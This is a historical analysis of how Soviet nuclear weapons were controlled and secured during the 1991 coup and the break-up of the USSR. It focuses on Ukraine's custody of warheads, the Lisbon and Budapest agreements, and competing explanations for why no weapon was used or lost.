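The numbers of weapons and the treaty dates come from Pifer, and the years in which Kazakhstan and Belarus became free of nuclear weapons come from DVIDS. Norris had counted somewhat fewer bombers in Ukraine and missiles in Belarus. Pifer counts about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, of which 1,240 were on missiles and most of the others were for the bombers' cruise missiles.

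All the missiles in Ukraine belonged to the 43rd Rocket Army, which had its headquarters in Vinnitsa. Until March 1993 the army also included the divisions in Belarus, so for more than a year after the Soviet collapse a headquarters in Ukraine supervised missiles in Belarus on orders from Russia.

### Oaths and pay in Ukraine

Colonel General Vladimir Mikhtyuk, a Russian by birth, commanded the 43rd Rocket Army. In late August 1991, just after Ukraine's parliament had voted for independence, its chairman, Leonid Kravchuk, called the senior Soviet commanders in the republic to a meeting in Kyiv. Harahan reports that twelve generals spoke and eleven rejected independence. Mikhtyuk told Kravchuk that his army was part of the Strategic Rocket Forces and could not join a Ukrainian one. Kravchuk accepted this at the time. The one general who supported Kravchuk, Kostiantyn Morozov, became Ukraine's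 defence minister.

The contest for the officers' loyalty began early in 1992. Members of the joint command were supposed to swear an oath to the Commonwealth as a whole, but Shaposhnikov ordered all troops in Russia to swear allegiance to Russia. His cable also went to Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. In February General Mikhail Bashkirov, who commanded the bomber division at Uzin, refused an order to move all his aircraft to Russia. According to Sokov, about half of the division's officers swore allegiance to Ukraine in mid-February, a little earlier than other sources suggest.

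On 5 April Kravchuk, now president, ordered his defence minister to take administrative control of all strategic forces in Ukraine. The order contradicted the December agreements, though Sokov allows that it may have been a response to Shaposhnikov's conduct. Officers could swear allegiance to Ukraine, leave the armed forces or go to Russia. The ministry set up a centre in Kyiv to handle pay, personnel, supply and maintenance for the missile and bomber units.

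It is uncertain how many of the missile officers swore the oath in 1992. Sokov writes that the officers of every strategic unit in Ukraine had sworn it by the end of April. Ukrainian officials told American diplomats in the autumn of 1993 that all military personnel in the country had sworn, except the Black Sea Fleet. But Mariana Budjeryn, whose *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) is the fullest history of Ukraine's disarmament, found that the senior missile commanders held out until February 1994. When Pifer discussed her book with other specialists, he admitted that he did not know what to make of the difference (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues 2025, in *The Disintegration of the USSR*).

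A specific account on Surf Wiki, a weak source, supports Budjeryn. Ukraine's new defence minister, Vitaly Radetskyi, summoned Mikhtyuk and two other generals to Kyiv in early 1994 and gave them fifteen minutes to decide whether to swear allegiance. Mikhtyuk and one other took the oath, and the third refused. The accounts are consistent if most of the officers swore in 1992 and their generals did not. Ukrainian diplomats would have had good reason to leave the generals out when they spoke to the Americans.

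#### Who held the warheads

Budjeryn originally wrote that Ukraine had taken over the depots at the missile and bomber bases, while Moscow kept the three central ones, at Makariv, Tsybulevo and Nadvirna. But Pifer recalled Ukrainian officials telling him in 1993 that their own personnel ran all the storage sites, and retired senior Russian officers confirmed this to him in 2008 and 2019. Budjeryn has since accepted the correction, citing the memoirs of General Mykola Filatov, who had commanded one of the missile divisions in Ukraine and wrote that the central depots joined the Ukrainian armed forces in 1992. According to Sokov, the last of the custodians did so in 1993.

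Between the spring of 1992 and the end of 1993, the 12th Main Directorate lost custody of nearly 2,000 strategic warheads to Ukraine. The retired Russian officers told Pifer that this had not greatly alarmed them, because they had served with the Ukrainian officers in the Soviet missile forces and trusted them to be responsible. They may have been playing down their concern about something they could not prevent, but no warhead disappeared.

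### The veto at Vinnitsa

In October 1991 the Ukrainian parliament claimed a right of control over the non-use of the weapons. Kravchuk later wanted to be able to stop a launch from Ukrainian territory, which the conference telephone did not allow, so he asked Ukrainian specialists to design a "blocking button" that would physically interrupt a launch order from Moscow. According to Budjeryn, the button proved infeasible.

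Blair believed in 1992 that Ukraine had recently acquired a primitive means of blocking Moscow's orders to the missile fields. Those orders normally passed through the army headquarters at Vinnitsa, where President Kravchuk now seemed able to cut communications. But in an emergency Moscow could bypass Vinnitsa through reserve channels meant to survive an American attack.

Ukrainian officials told American diplomats that the missiles could not be launched unless Kravchuk also gave the order. Budjeryn thinks they were referring to a code shared by Kravchuk and Mikhtyuk, which Kravchuk would have passed on by word of mouth. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out any order from Moscow until he had heard the code. Budjeryn calls this a procedural veto, because it had no connection to the equipment and depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's willingness to refuse his superiors in the Strategic Rocket Forces.

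If Budjeryn and the wiki account are right about the oath, Mikhtyuk had not sworn allegiance to Ukraine for most of the time that Kravchuk's veto depended on him. Even if he was loyal, that might not have been enough, because the General Staff could also launch land-based missiles remotely, without their crews. The veto was never tested in a crisis. It would probably have worked against a hesitant Russian government that did not want to be seen bypassing Ukraine, but it was much weaker against one determined to launch.

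### What operational control would have required

Preventing a launch is much easier than carrying one out. To use the missiles itself, Ukraine would have had to overcome the blocking devices, replace Moscow's command network with its own, give the missiles new targets and keep the warheads working.

In the autumn of 1991 the new Ukrainian general staff studied whether the weapons could deter Russia and whether Ukraine could take control of them. The findings on deterrence were discouraging. All the missiles were aimed at the United States, and their minimum range was too long for them to hit Moscow or anything else in Russia west of the Urals. To aim them at more distant Russian targets, Ukraine would have needed new targeting data and complete control of the command system.

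The bombers did not have the same range problem, but the 12th Main Directorate had ordered the flight data removed from their cruise missiles before the custodians changed sides. The Russian military called the result a "zero flight path". This was probably the most effective step anyone in Moscow took to protect those weapons from their new owners, and it did not depend on anybody's loyalty afterwards.

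The study found that Ukraine could, in principle, take control of the weapons. Khartron, an institute in Kharkiv that had designed guidance systems for Soviet missiles, reportedly worked on the problem until about the end of 1992. Strategic Rocket Forces experts thought Ukraine could have operational control within nine months.

The Russian experts who gave the nine-month estimate knew the system better than any outsider, but they had an interest in making the danger look close, because that encouraged Washington to press Kyiv. The CIA later estimated that someone could defeat a lock in days or weeks. This is consistent with the Russian estimate, because the CIA was considering one weapon and the Russians were considering a whole force.

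#### Keeping the warheads alive

Pifer describes a meeting soon after independence at which senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army told foreign and defence ministry officials what an independent nuclear force would need. Warheads required delicate handling and lasted no more than 10 to 15 years. Their tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, decays and has to be replaced. Ukraine had no test site and no Soviet test data to check that old or altered warheads still worked. Many of the warheads and missiles would be past their service life by the end of the 1990s. The officials left expecting the force to cost billions of dollars, and possibly tens of billions.

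Ukraine could not make replacement warheads either. It mined and milled uranium, but it could not enrich it or separate plutonium. Budjeryn writes that it never got further than a feasibility study for an enrichment plant. According to an unconfirmed report, a physics institute in Kharkiv asked one of the two Soviet weapons laboratories for its manuals on maintaining warheads in December 1991, and received them because the laboratory's staff still thought of Kharkiv as part of the same country.

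Maintenance problems began sooner than the officers had predicted. In June 1993 Mikhtyuk took two regiments of SS-19s off alert because parts inside the warheads had expired. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's statement in 1992 that all the missiles in the three states were already off combat alert. The depot at Pervomaysk then held 240 warheads, about five times its normal capacity. Mikhtyuk complained that the Strategic Rocket Forces would not send technicians, components or money. In November a team of Russian engineers warned of a possible disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Moscow was hardly a neutral judge of Ukraine's ability to keep the weapons safely, particularly if it was withholding the parts, but Mikhtyuk had been giving Kyiv the same warning.

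### Did Ukraine ever have usable weapons?

The Cato Institute, an American research group, argues that Ukraine never had a deterrent to give up, because it could not launch the missiles or use the warheads, and could not have maintained them safely. It cites Harahan's official history, in which he writes that the authority to launch undeniably remained in Moscow.

Harahan also writes in that passage that the "preplanned launch codes" remained in the rocket army's underground command centres, including those in Ukraine. If these codes unlocked the missiles, Ukraine was much closer to being able to use them than the Cato Institute suggests. But the codes may have done nothing without a further message from Moscow, and Harahan does not say which was the case. He also reports that some military analysts thought Ukraine had the skills to field a nuclear force.

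Sokov argues the opposite, that Ukraine became a nuclear state in fact because it controlled the missiles and bombers in 1992 and the warheads by 1993. By his account, it lacked only the codes, and there were persistent rumours that it was working on them.

Sokov's "all it lacked" understates the obstacles, since his own account of the general staff study includes the missiles' range and targeting among them. Budjeryn's position, as NTI reports it, lies between the two. Ukraine had inherited an enormous force but had neither operational control of it nor the means to sustain it. On the evidence, Ukraine could not have fired a missile on any given day in 1992 or 1993. With a determined effort it could probably have acquired a small, unreliable force within a year or two, but it would then have struggled to keep it for a decade.

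Yurii Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear members of parliament, believed that the weapons' presence made Ukraine safer even if they did not work. Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian specialist who interviewed Kravchuk in 2016, says that he was apparently interested in a national deterrent, and she treats his request for American money to build a dismantling plant as a possible route to one. Such a plant might also help a government rebuild warheads.

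### Belarus and Kazakhstan waver

Ukraine's example influenced Belarus. In April 1992 the Belarusian defence minister, Pavel Kozlovski, asked for compensation and security guarantees in return for renouncing the weapons. Stanislav Shushkevich, the country's leader, told army commanders that he felt more confident with nuclear weapons behind him. On 11 April Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan stated that they, like Russia, were heirs to the Soviet Union's property, including its nuclear weapons, but Belarus took the matter no further.

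Nazarbaev, the president of Kazakhstan, mostly kept quiet and watched what happened to Ukraine. In May he pointed out that both of his large neighbours had nuclear weapons, and that people in both had claims on his territory. Then he tried to keep the missiles in Kazakhstan at a Russian base. Yeltsin signed a joint statement agreeing to this but had to withdraw it, because the United States objected and it would have weakened Moscow's case against Ukraine. Kazakhstan had no plants that could maintain the missiles or the warheads, so a Russian base was the most it could hope for.

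### Why all three gave them up

#### Their own pledges

Before independence, Ukraine had promised to be non-nuclear. In July 1990 its parliament voted almost unanimously for a declaration of sovereignty that included a commitment not to accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, and it repeated the commitment in October 1991. Budjeryn notes that members hardly debated the commitment. Many Ukrainians associated nuclear technology with Moscow and with the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and some politicians thought the world would accept Ukraine's departure from the Soviet Union only if it left without nuclear weapons. Leaders in Kazakhstan had also used anti-nuclear feeling to win support for independence, and they could not easily change position a few months later.

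#### The Lisbon Protocol

The US government had not always been sure that it wanted only one nuclear successor to the Soviet Union. Scowcroft had seen some advantage in dividing the arsenal, and a few other officials thought that a nuclear Ukraine could protect itself against a resurgent Russia. The secretary of state, James Baker, disagreed, and nobody in the government chose to challenge him. He travelled to Moscow, Kyiv, Minsk and Almaty in the week before the Soviet Union ended.

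The United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992. It made the four former Soviet states parties to the START treaty and committed Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". The leaders of these three states each promised in a separate letter to remove all the nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years. Blair thought at the time that the loose wording and long deadline could still allow more nuclear states to emerge.

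Belarus ratified START in February 1993 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty later that year. Kazakhstan joined the treaty in February 1994. Ukraine held out longest. Budjeryn argues that each state's willingness to disarm depended largely on its relations with Russia. Ukraine was quarrelling with Russia over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and the price of gas.

#### Ownership and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

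During 1992 Ukrainian politicians began to claim that Ukraine owned the weapons, if only until it could dismantle them. Members of parliament called the country a "temporary nuclear power". The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such category. It recognises five nuclear states, including the Soviet Union, and any other state must join without nuclear weapons. The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* summarises Budjeryn's argument that the treaty was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge under heavy diplomatic pressure.

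The treaty could not have moved the warheads by itself, but Washington made membership a condition of normal relations with the new states, and Ukraine badly needed recognition, loans and trade. In June 1992 Bush and Yeltsin also agreed to abolish all land-based missiles with several warheads, a ban that became part of the START II treaty the next January. It would cover every missile in Ukraine, whose factories had built most of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles.

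In the summer of 1993, after the joint command had collapsed, Ukraine nevertheless moved towards keeping some weapons. Kravchuk had said in May that if the weapons were Russian, the 43rd Rocket Army would be an army of occupation. Leonid Kuchma, then prime minister, wanted to take operational control of the 46 SS-24s, which Ukraine had designed and built. In July parliament voted 226 to 15 for a doctrine that declared the weapons Ukrainian property.

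#### Money, gas and the bargain of 1994

Ukraine could not afford the policy it had just adopted. Between June and December 1993, prices rose by at least 50 per cent every month. The country owed Russia about $2.5 billion for oil and gas, and the Russian state gas company cut deliveries by a quarter one week before the two presidents' September meeting at Massandra, in Crimea. Yeltsin offered to cancel debt and supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in exchange for the warheads and the fleet. Kravchuk agreed, but the deal collapsed almost at once amid public anger in Kyiv, and Morozov resigned. In November the parliament approved START with so many conditions that Washington and Moscow refused to accept the vote.

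The Americans then joined the negotiations directly. On 14 January 1994 Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia. In return, Russia would supply reactor fuel equal in value to the warheads' uranium, and the United States would pay to destroy the silos, missiles and bombers. Ukrainian officials had once estimated that disarmament would cost over $2.5 billion, while the United States had offered $175 million. The Wilson Center reports that the Americans eventually spent $630 million over ten years.

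Ukraine's leaders also asked for security guarantees. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on its security. The memorandum gave "assurances", including respect for Ukraine's borders, rather than guarantees, and did not specify what would happen if a signatory broke them. Russia broke them when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

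American pressure and Ukraine's poverty seem to have mattered most in Ukraine's decision to disarm. The pressure was constant from December 1991, and poverty made it hard to resist. The assurances of 1994 came after the Ukrainian government had largely decided to disarm. A foreign ministry memorandum of February 1993 had already recommended giving up both the warheads and the missiles, and most of the defence ministry agreed. The negotiations that followed settled how and when Ukraine would disarm and how much it would receive in return. Pifer suspects that the government may also have used its more belligerent parliament to raise the price. When he asked a former senior Ukrainian official about this in 2019, the official avoided the question.

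Budjeryn found no widespread worry in Kyiv in the early 1990s about a major Russian attack. Such a fear might have changed Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons. The most outspoken advocate of keeping them seemed to Pifer more interested in deterring the United States than Russia.

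## How far design, personal choice, motive and luck explain the outcome

By 1996, when the last strategic warheads left Ukraine and Belarus, the Soviet arsenal had gone through six years of upheaval with no launch and no proven loss. Some people credit the designers of the safeguards, some credit the officers who operated them, and some say nobody in a position to use a weapon wanted to. Others think the world was lucky. The answer matters to other countries because they can copy safeguards, but they cannot count on having sensible generals or plotters who have no use for missiles.

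### Design

Blair made the fullest case for design as the explanation a year after the coup. He wrote that the Soviet safeguards "remained intact and effective during and after the breakup", and traced them to an obsession with central control and a political culture of collective decisions. He conceded that the coup had "compromised and degraded" the command system, but thought the system had kept strict negative control throughout. He expected its Russian-led successor to withstand far greater turbulence.

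Kramer thought the complexity of the launch procedure was itself a safeguard, and that the plotters therefore lowered the risk of a launch when they cut off Gorbachev's terminal. His argument is weaker if the General Staff had its own way to launch, as some witnesses said, because the generals would not have needed that terminal.

Podvig thinks the Soviet Union's strategic decision to plan for retaliation after an attack perhaps did more than any device to protect it from false alarms and accidents. That decision gave officers time to wait for confirmation before they acted on an alarm.

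The best evidence for any of these claims would be a determined but failed attempt to bypass the safeguards. The coup provides no such evidence, because the plotters never tried to launch. The closest case is Ukraine, which had custody of the warheads by 1993 and, as far as the evidence shows, never obtained working unlock codes. But its government never committed to an all-out effort, so the case is evidence only that the safeguards could withstand a hesitant attempt.

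Blair himself doubted that any command system could cope with full-scale civil war or with collusion among the people at the top. He wrote that nuclear safety ultimately depends on "the competence, virtue, and rationality of the nation's leaders", and he thought the coup had raised serious doubts about all three.

### Personal choice

Feaver summarises the pessimists' view of nuclear control as "Wetware trumps software, which trumps hardware." "Wetware" is engineers' slang for the human brain. An officer can defeat even the best-built lock by telling a friend the unlock code.

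Tertrais lists occasions when only one person or a few people kept a crisis from becoming a disaster. He includes Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who is said to have refused to launch a nuclear torpedo near Cuba in October 1962, and the three service chiefs who decided to keep the plotters of 1991 away from the strategic forces. He also quotes Theodore Caplow's suggestion that thousands of obscure soldiers must have taken greater care with nuclear weapons than people take with any other complex machinery. Sokov calls the motivation of military personnel the strongest defence against losing control of the weapons in an upheaval, because soldiers are usually less affected by political shifts and will guard the weapons until things settle down.

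The coup is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. No commander is known to have received a launch order, so none had the chance to refuse one, and the evidence for the pact among the service chiefs is a few conversations. Tertrais notes that the writer Peter Vincent Pry thinks General Maksimov recalled his mobile missiles so that he could supervise the crews directly, whereas admirers treat the recall as defiance. If Pry is right, Maksimov was worried about his own men as well as the plotters.

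Obedience can also make weapons less safe. If the navigator near Khabarovsk told the truth, the custodians obeyed orders that put nuclear bombs on aircraft during the coup. Feaver similarly argues that the American general Curtis LeMay's idea of professional duty would have led him to escalate in an extreme crisis.

The devices still matter under Feaver's ranking, because good design determines how many people must make bad choices before a weapon is used. Three conspirators were enough to take the Cheget away from Gorbachev. A launch would also have needed the service commanders and the officers at the central command post, so one bad choice was much less likely to be fatal.

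### Motive

The plotters of August 1991 are not known to have considered a nuclear strike, and Ukraine's leaders wanted recognition, money and security. If nobody with access wanted to use a weapon, the locks and rules were never fully tested, and their record in those years is weak evidence of whether they would have stopped a determined attempt.

This explanation is simple and covers both the coup and the break-up without relying on individual heroism. It fits the events in Baku less well, because somebody there apparently did want the weapons. It also depends on knowing what people intended, and the plotters had good reason afterwards to play down any recklessness.

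The theft of nuclear material shows how much difference a motive can make. According to Sokov, the Soviet Union designed its controls on weapons-grade material mainly to stop foreign spies. An ordinary thief had no customers at home and could not travel abroad, so the material was worth almost nothing to him. That changed in 1992, when prices were freed, travel became easier, and salaries in the defence industry collapsed.

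Leonid Smirnov, who worked at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, had read in the press that nuclear material could sell for a lot of money. He began taking highly enriched uranium home, 50 to 70 grams at a time, while his colleagues were out smoking. Each theft was within the losses the accounting rules allowed, and the gates had no radiation detectors. After five months and what must have been at least twenty thefts, he had 1.5 kilograms in a jar on his balcony. He set out for Moscow to look for a buyer, met three friends at the railway station, and was with them when the police arrested them for something else.

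The controls at Podolsk had apparently been good enough for decades, but they failed within months of the economic reform that gave an employee a reason to steal uranium powder. Warheads were much harder to steal, though the absence of warhead thefts may be due as much to a lack of buyers as to physical security.

Motives can also change quickly. Ukraine went from renouncing nuclear weapons to claiming ownership of them in about two years, and a group of plotters facing prison might have changed their minds within hours.

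### Luck

Sokov thinks control of the weapons was very precarious, and he warns that "next time we might not be as lucky." He considers Baku and the break-up closer calls than the coup, although the coup drew most of the attention abroad. Giles, a defence analyst who compared four nuclear crises for the same volume, also concludes that the margin of safety was uncomfortably thin.

Any good outcome can be called lucky, so a claim of luck needs particular events that could easily have gone another way. The best example is from Baku, where a crowd on the runway scattered instead of charging the loaded bombers, and armed men on their way did not arrive in time. Nobody can say what would have happened if the crowd had charged or the men had arrived. Pauly and Sagan quote a senior American energy official as saying of such situations that "once the firefight starts, it is a crapshoot."

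The usual example of how the coup could have led to disaster is a false alarm during the three days when the president could not join a conference. Podvig reports that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, so one could well have come during those days. But no known alarm had ever started the launch procedure, and a disaster would have required a second large mistake besides the false alarm. Giles adds that the United States might have noticed the Soviet alert and gone on alert itself.

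The timing also helped. Podvig points out that relations with the West were much less tense in the last Soviet years, which reduced the danger that anyone would launch in response to an alarm. The same plot would have been more frightening in the autumn of 1983. But the timing was only partly luck, because the plotters were trying to stop the same reforms that had calmed relations with the West.

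### Optimists and pessimists

Scholars had been arguing about nuclear control for years before the Soviet Union collapsed, beginning with the question of what would happen if more countries acquired the bomb. Optimists, most famously Kenneth Waltz, expected new nuclear states to be careful because the consequences of a mistake would be so severe. Pessimists such as Scott Sagan replied that the organisations that look after weapons have rivalries, shortages and bad habits. Sagan drew on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents will happen sooner or later in some systems, however careful the operators are. In these systems, the parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it.

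According to Feaver, optimists expect a crisis like the Soviet one to strain command systems without making them fail, and most apparent near misses to look less alarming on closer inspection. Pessimists expect politics and lack of money to weaken safeguards, and hurried improvisation to cause new problems.

Feaver finds three things in Sokov's history that support the optimists. The custodians' sense of professionalism partly protected them from the political chaos, the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited what Ukraine's leaders felt free to do, and the United States, which might have made matters worse, acted carefully.

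Feaver counts eight points on the other side. Some are problems that the remedies caused. The rush to move warheads out of danger left depots overcrowded and records incomplete. Four presidents were promised shared control that the equipment did not provide, and the promise encouraged Ukraine to seek its own veto. Other problems came from the lack of authority at the top. After December 1991 the joint command had no effective political superior, and unpaid officers began to organise. Feaver also notes that Moscow had advantages that another government might lack. It had overwhelming conventional forces, except in its dealings with Ukraine, and it could trust Washington not to exploit the crisis.

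Sokov's most important point is that some control was lost. The coup plotters could issue what looked like proper orders to raise the alert. Then, in the autumn of 1991, the Soviet government came to believe it could no longer order strategic weapons out of the republics. He writes that Bush had proposed abolishing land-based missiles with several warheads, which would have emptied every missile silo in Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Foreign ministry experts in Moscow advised against it, partly because they expected both republics to object, though nobody tested whether they would.

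One of the eight points does not hold up. Feaver writes that a cable sent to Ukraine by mistake, ordering officers to swear loyalty to Russia, led Kravchuk to halt the withdrawal of tactical weapons. Sokov links the cable only to Kravchuk's 5 April decree on the strategic forces, and only as a possibility. The halt came in February, with a different justification.

Feaver could also have conceded more to the optimists. General Lebed's missing bombs seem to have been a failure of record-keeping, and Podvig's research suggests that the false alarm of 1983 was less dangerous than commonly believed, which is what optimists predict about near misses. Delays built into the Soviet launch procedure also gave people time to stop a failure from spreading. On balance, the pessimists are still more convincing about how control was eroding, though the optimists have a stronger case about how far the erosion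 had gone. Feaver admits that the case cannot settle the dispute, because no breach was large enough to produce a catastrophe.

### What a near miss can teach

A near miss is hard to learn from because it supports two opposite lessons. Pauly and Sagan quote the organisation scholars James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, who used the example of a pilot who avoids a collision. The episode shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. Sagan's own comparison, which Feaver repeats, is with a passenger whose aircraft lands safely after the wing cracks and the engines fail. The passenger will be glad to be alive but will not praise the aircraft.

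Pauly and Sagan suggest asking three questions about any such incident. The first is how close it came to disaster. A power station is closer to an accident if four of its five safety devices fail than if two do. The second is what prevented disaster. The incident is evidence of safety if people had foreseen it and prepared for it, and evidence of danger if they were saved by luck. The third is what the organisation learned. If it changed its practices, the same thing is less likely to happen again.

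| | How close was it? | What saved the day? | What was learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baku, January 1990 | Armed men reportedly attacked one unit, and a crowd blocked the bombers. Unknown: who the attackers were and whether the warheads had good locks. | Improvised cannon fire, and perhaps trenches dug in advance (one source). | The army cleared most other republics. Unknown: whether anyone reviewed the incident. |
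| The coup, August 1991 | The president lost contact for three days. Unknown: whether the plotters could have launched, and whether aircraft carried live weapons. | Nobody tried to launch. The need for many officers to cooperate was never put to the test. | The KGB lost the president's guards and telephones. The three terminals stayed as they were. |
| The break-up, 1991 to 1996 | Ukraine gained the warheads but not control of the launch system. Unknown: how far its specialists got. | Codes held in Moscow, the cost of a Ukrainian arsenal, American pressure and disciplined custodians. | Russia and Ukraine checked serial numbers together. A wider count came years later. |

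Baku fares worst on the second question. Pauly and Sagan see no sign that the Soviet government had planned for a mass uprising near its weapons, and they point out that moving the warheads to safety exposed them to the crowd. If a commander did order the trenches in advance, however, someone had at least foreseen an attack on the unit.

The most useful lesson from Baku was to move weapons out of turbulent republics. The army had already withdrawn them from the most turbulent ones, so fewer places were at risk during the coup and the break-up. The changes after the coup were narrower. In 1992 Western analysts told The Moscow Times that the briefcase still only authorised a strike, and that they saw no reason to think the generals' separate control of the weapons had changed. Podvig doubts that outsiders can find out how much the nuclear organisations learned, because the records are secret.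 Secrecy may also keep one part of the military from learning what happened in another.

### How little one success proves

The fact that no weapon was used reveals little about how great the risk was, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that an observer in 1989 thought the coming upheaval was equally likely to carry a 1, 10 or 30 per cent risk of an unauthorised launch. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real risk.

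| If the true risk was | Chance of no launch | Observer's belief before | Observer's belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 33 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 33 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 70 per cent | 33 per cent | 27 per cent |

No launch was the most likely result under all three estimates of the risk, so observing it should hardly change the observer's mind. The average of the estimates, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is, falls only from about 14 per cent to 12. If Baku, the coup and the break-up were independent tests with the same risk, three crises without a launch would still leave a 17 per cent chance that the highest estimate, 30 per cent, was correct. It would take nine crises without a launch to favour a risk of 1 per cent over one of 30 per cent by twenty to one, and 32 to favour it over one of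 10 per cent by the same ratio.

An observer would learn far more from the details of a near miss, such as a general refusing an order or a lock stopping a thief, than from the fact that nothing exploded.

The record on lost warheads is better evidence, because there were many more chances to fail. By Norris's estimate, Ukraine and Belarus had about 3,000 tactical warheads in January 1992, and all of them were in Russia by May. If each warhead had a separate one-in-a-thousand risk of being lost, the chance that all of them would arrive would have been only about 5 per cent. At the 1 per cent risk in Cheney's television example, it would have been practically zero. This calculation is also only illustrative. The risks were not truly separate, since one corrupt depot chief could have lost several warheads at once, and no full public count proves that none went missing. The calculation still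 suggests that the custodians deserve more confidence than the launch procedure, which nobody put to a comparable test.

### France in 1961 and China in 1966 and 1967

Other nuclear states have had political crises, and two of them help to show what was unusual about the Soviet one.

In April 1961 four French generals rebelled in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, while French scientists in the Sahara were preparing a nuclear test. According to Tertrais, de Gaulle had the test brought forward from 1 May. One of the rebels, Maurice Challe, telephoned the general in charge, Jean Thiry, and asked him not to explode the bomb but to "keep it for us, it will always be useful." Thiry hesitated, then fired the device at dawn on 25 April, not knowing that the revolt had collapsed a few hours earlier. The test partly failed, yielding about one kiloton instead of the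 expected 6 to 18.

Tertrais thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge, and that the fear of capture mattered more to the people at the test site. He doubts the device was ever in real danger. Giles is less sure and suggests France kept control through luck rather than design.

The rebels' lack of interest mattered in France too, since two of the leading generals had opposed the nuclear programme. But the French outcome depended far more on one man, Thiry, who had contradictory orders and faced a choice that nobody else at the site had the authority to make. There was also much less to seize, only a single device that needed equipment at the test tower to explode. Tertrais contrasts the French case with the Soviet coup, in which he believes control of nuclear weapons was a central point. Sokov, in the same volume, calls the issue marginal. The plotters left Gorbachev's terminal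 unused in a guest house for a day, which supports Sokov.

China's crisis was more violent. Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and encouraged young radicals to attack the authorities. In the volume's chapter on China, Mark Stokes describes how staff at the main weapons factory split into factions. In October 1966 the new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across populated parts of China, a test that some people regarded as unauthorised. Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, later called the possible consequences of a failure "too ghastly to contemplate." Early in 1967 Mao's nephew led an attempt to occupy nuclear facilities, and a regional commander threatened to seize the test site unless Mao restrained the radicals. In February troops killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper office that radicals, some of them from the weapons factory,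 had occupied. The army then took over the factory.

In the Soviet Union nobody fought over the factories, and the custodians did not split into armed factions. The Soviet leaders who caused the trouble were also trying to preserve central authority, while Mao was deliberately undermining it. Mao's radicals were interested in the weapons themselves and the Soviet plotters were not, so motive protected China much less.

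China may have learned more from its crisis, although the evidence is indirect. In 1969 it began moving its main warhead store to tunnels in remote mountains, and it has kept warheads under a separate organisation from the missile units ever since. Stokes connects this with the unrest, but he also mentions the fear of a Soviet attack, and surveyors had identified the area as a possible site for a store in 1958. Giles points out that keeping warheads away from missiles makes it easier for an enemy to disarm a country by striking first.
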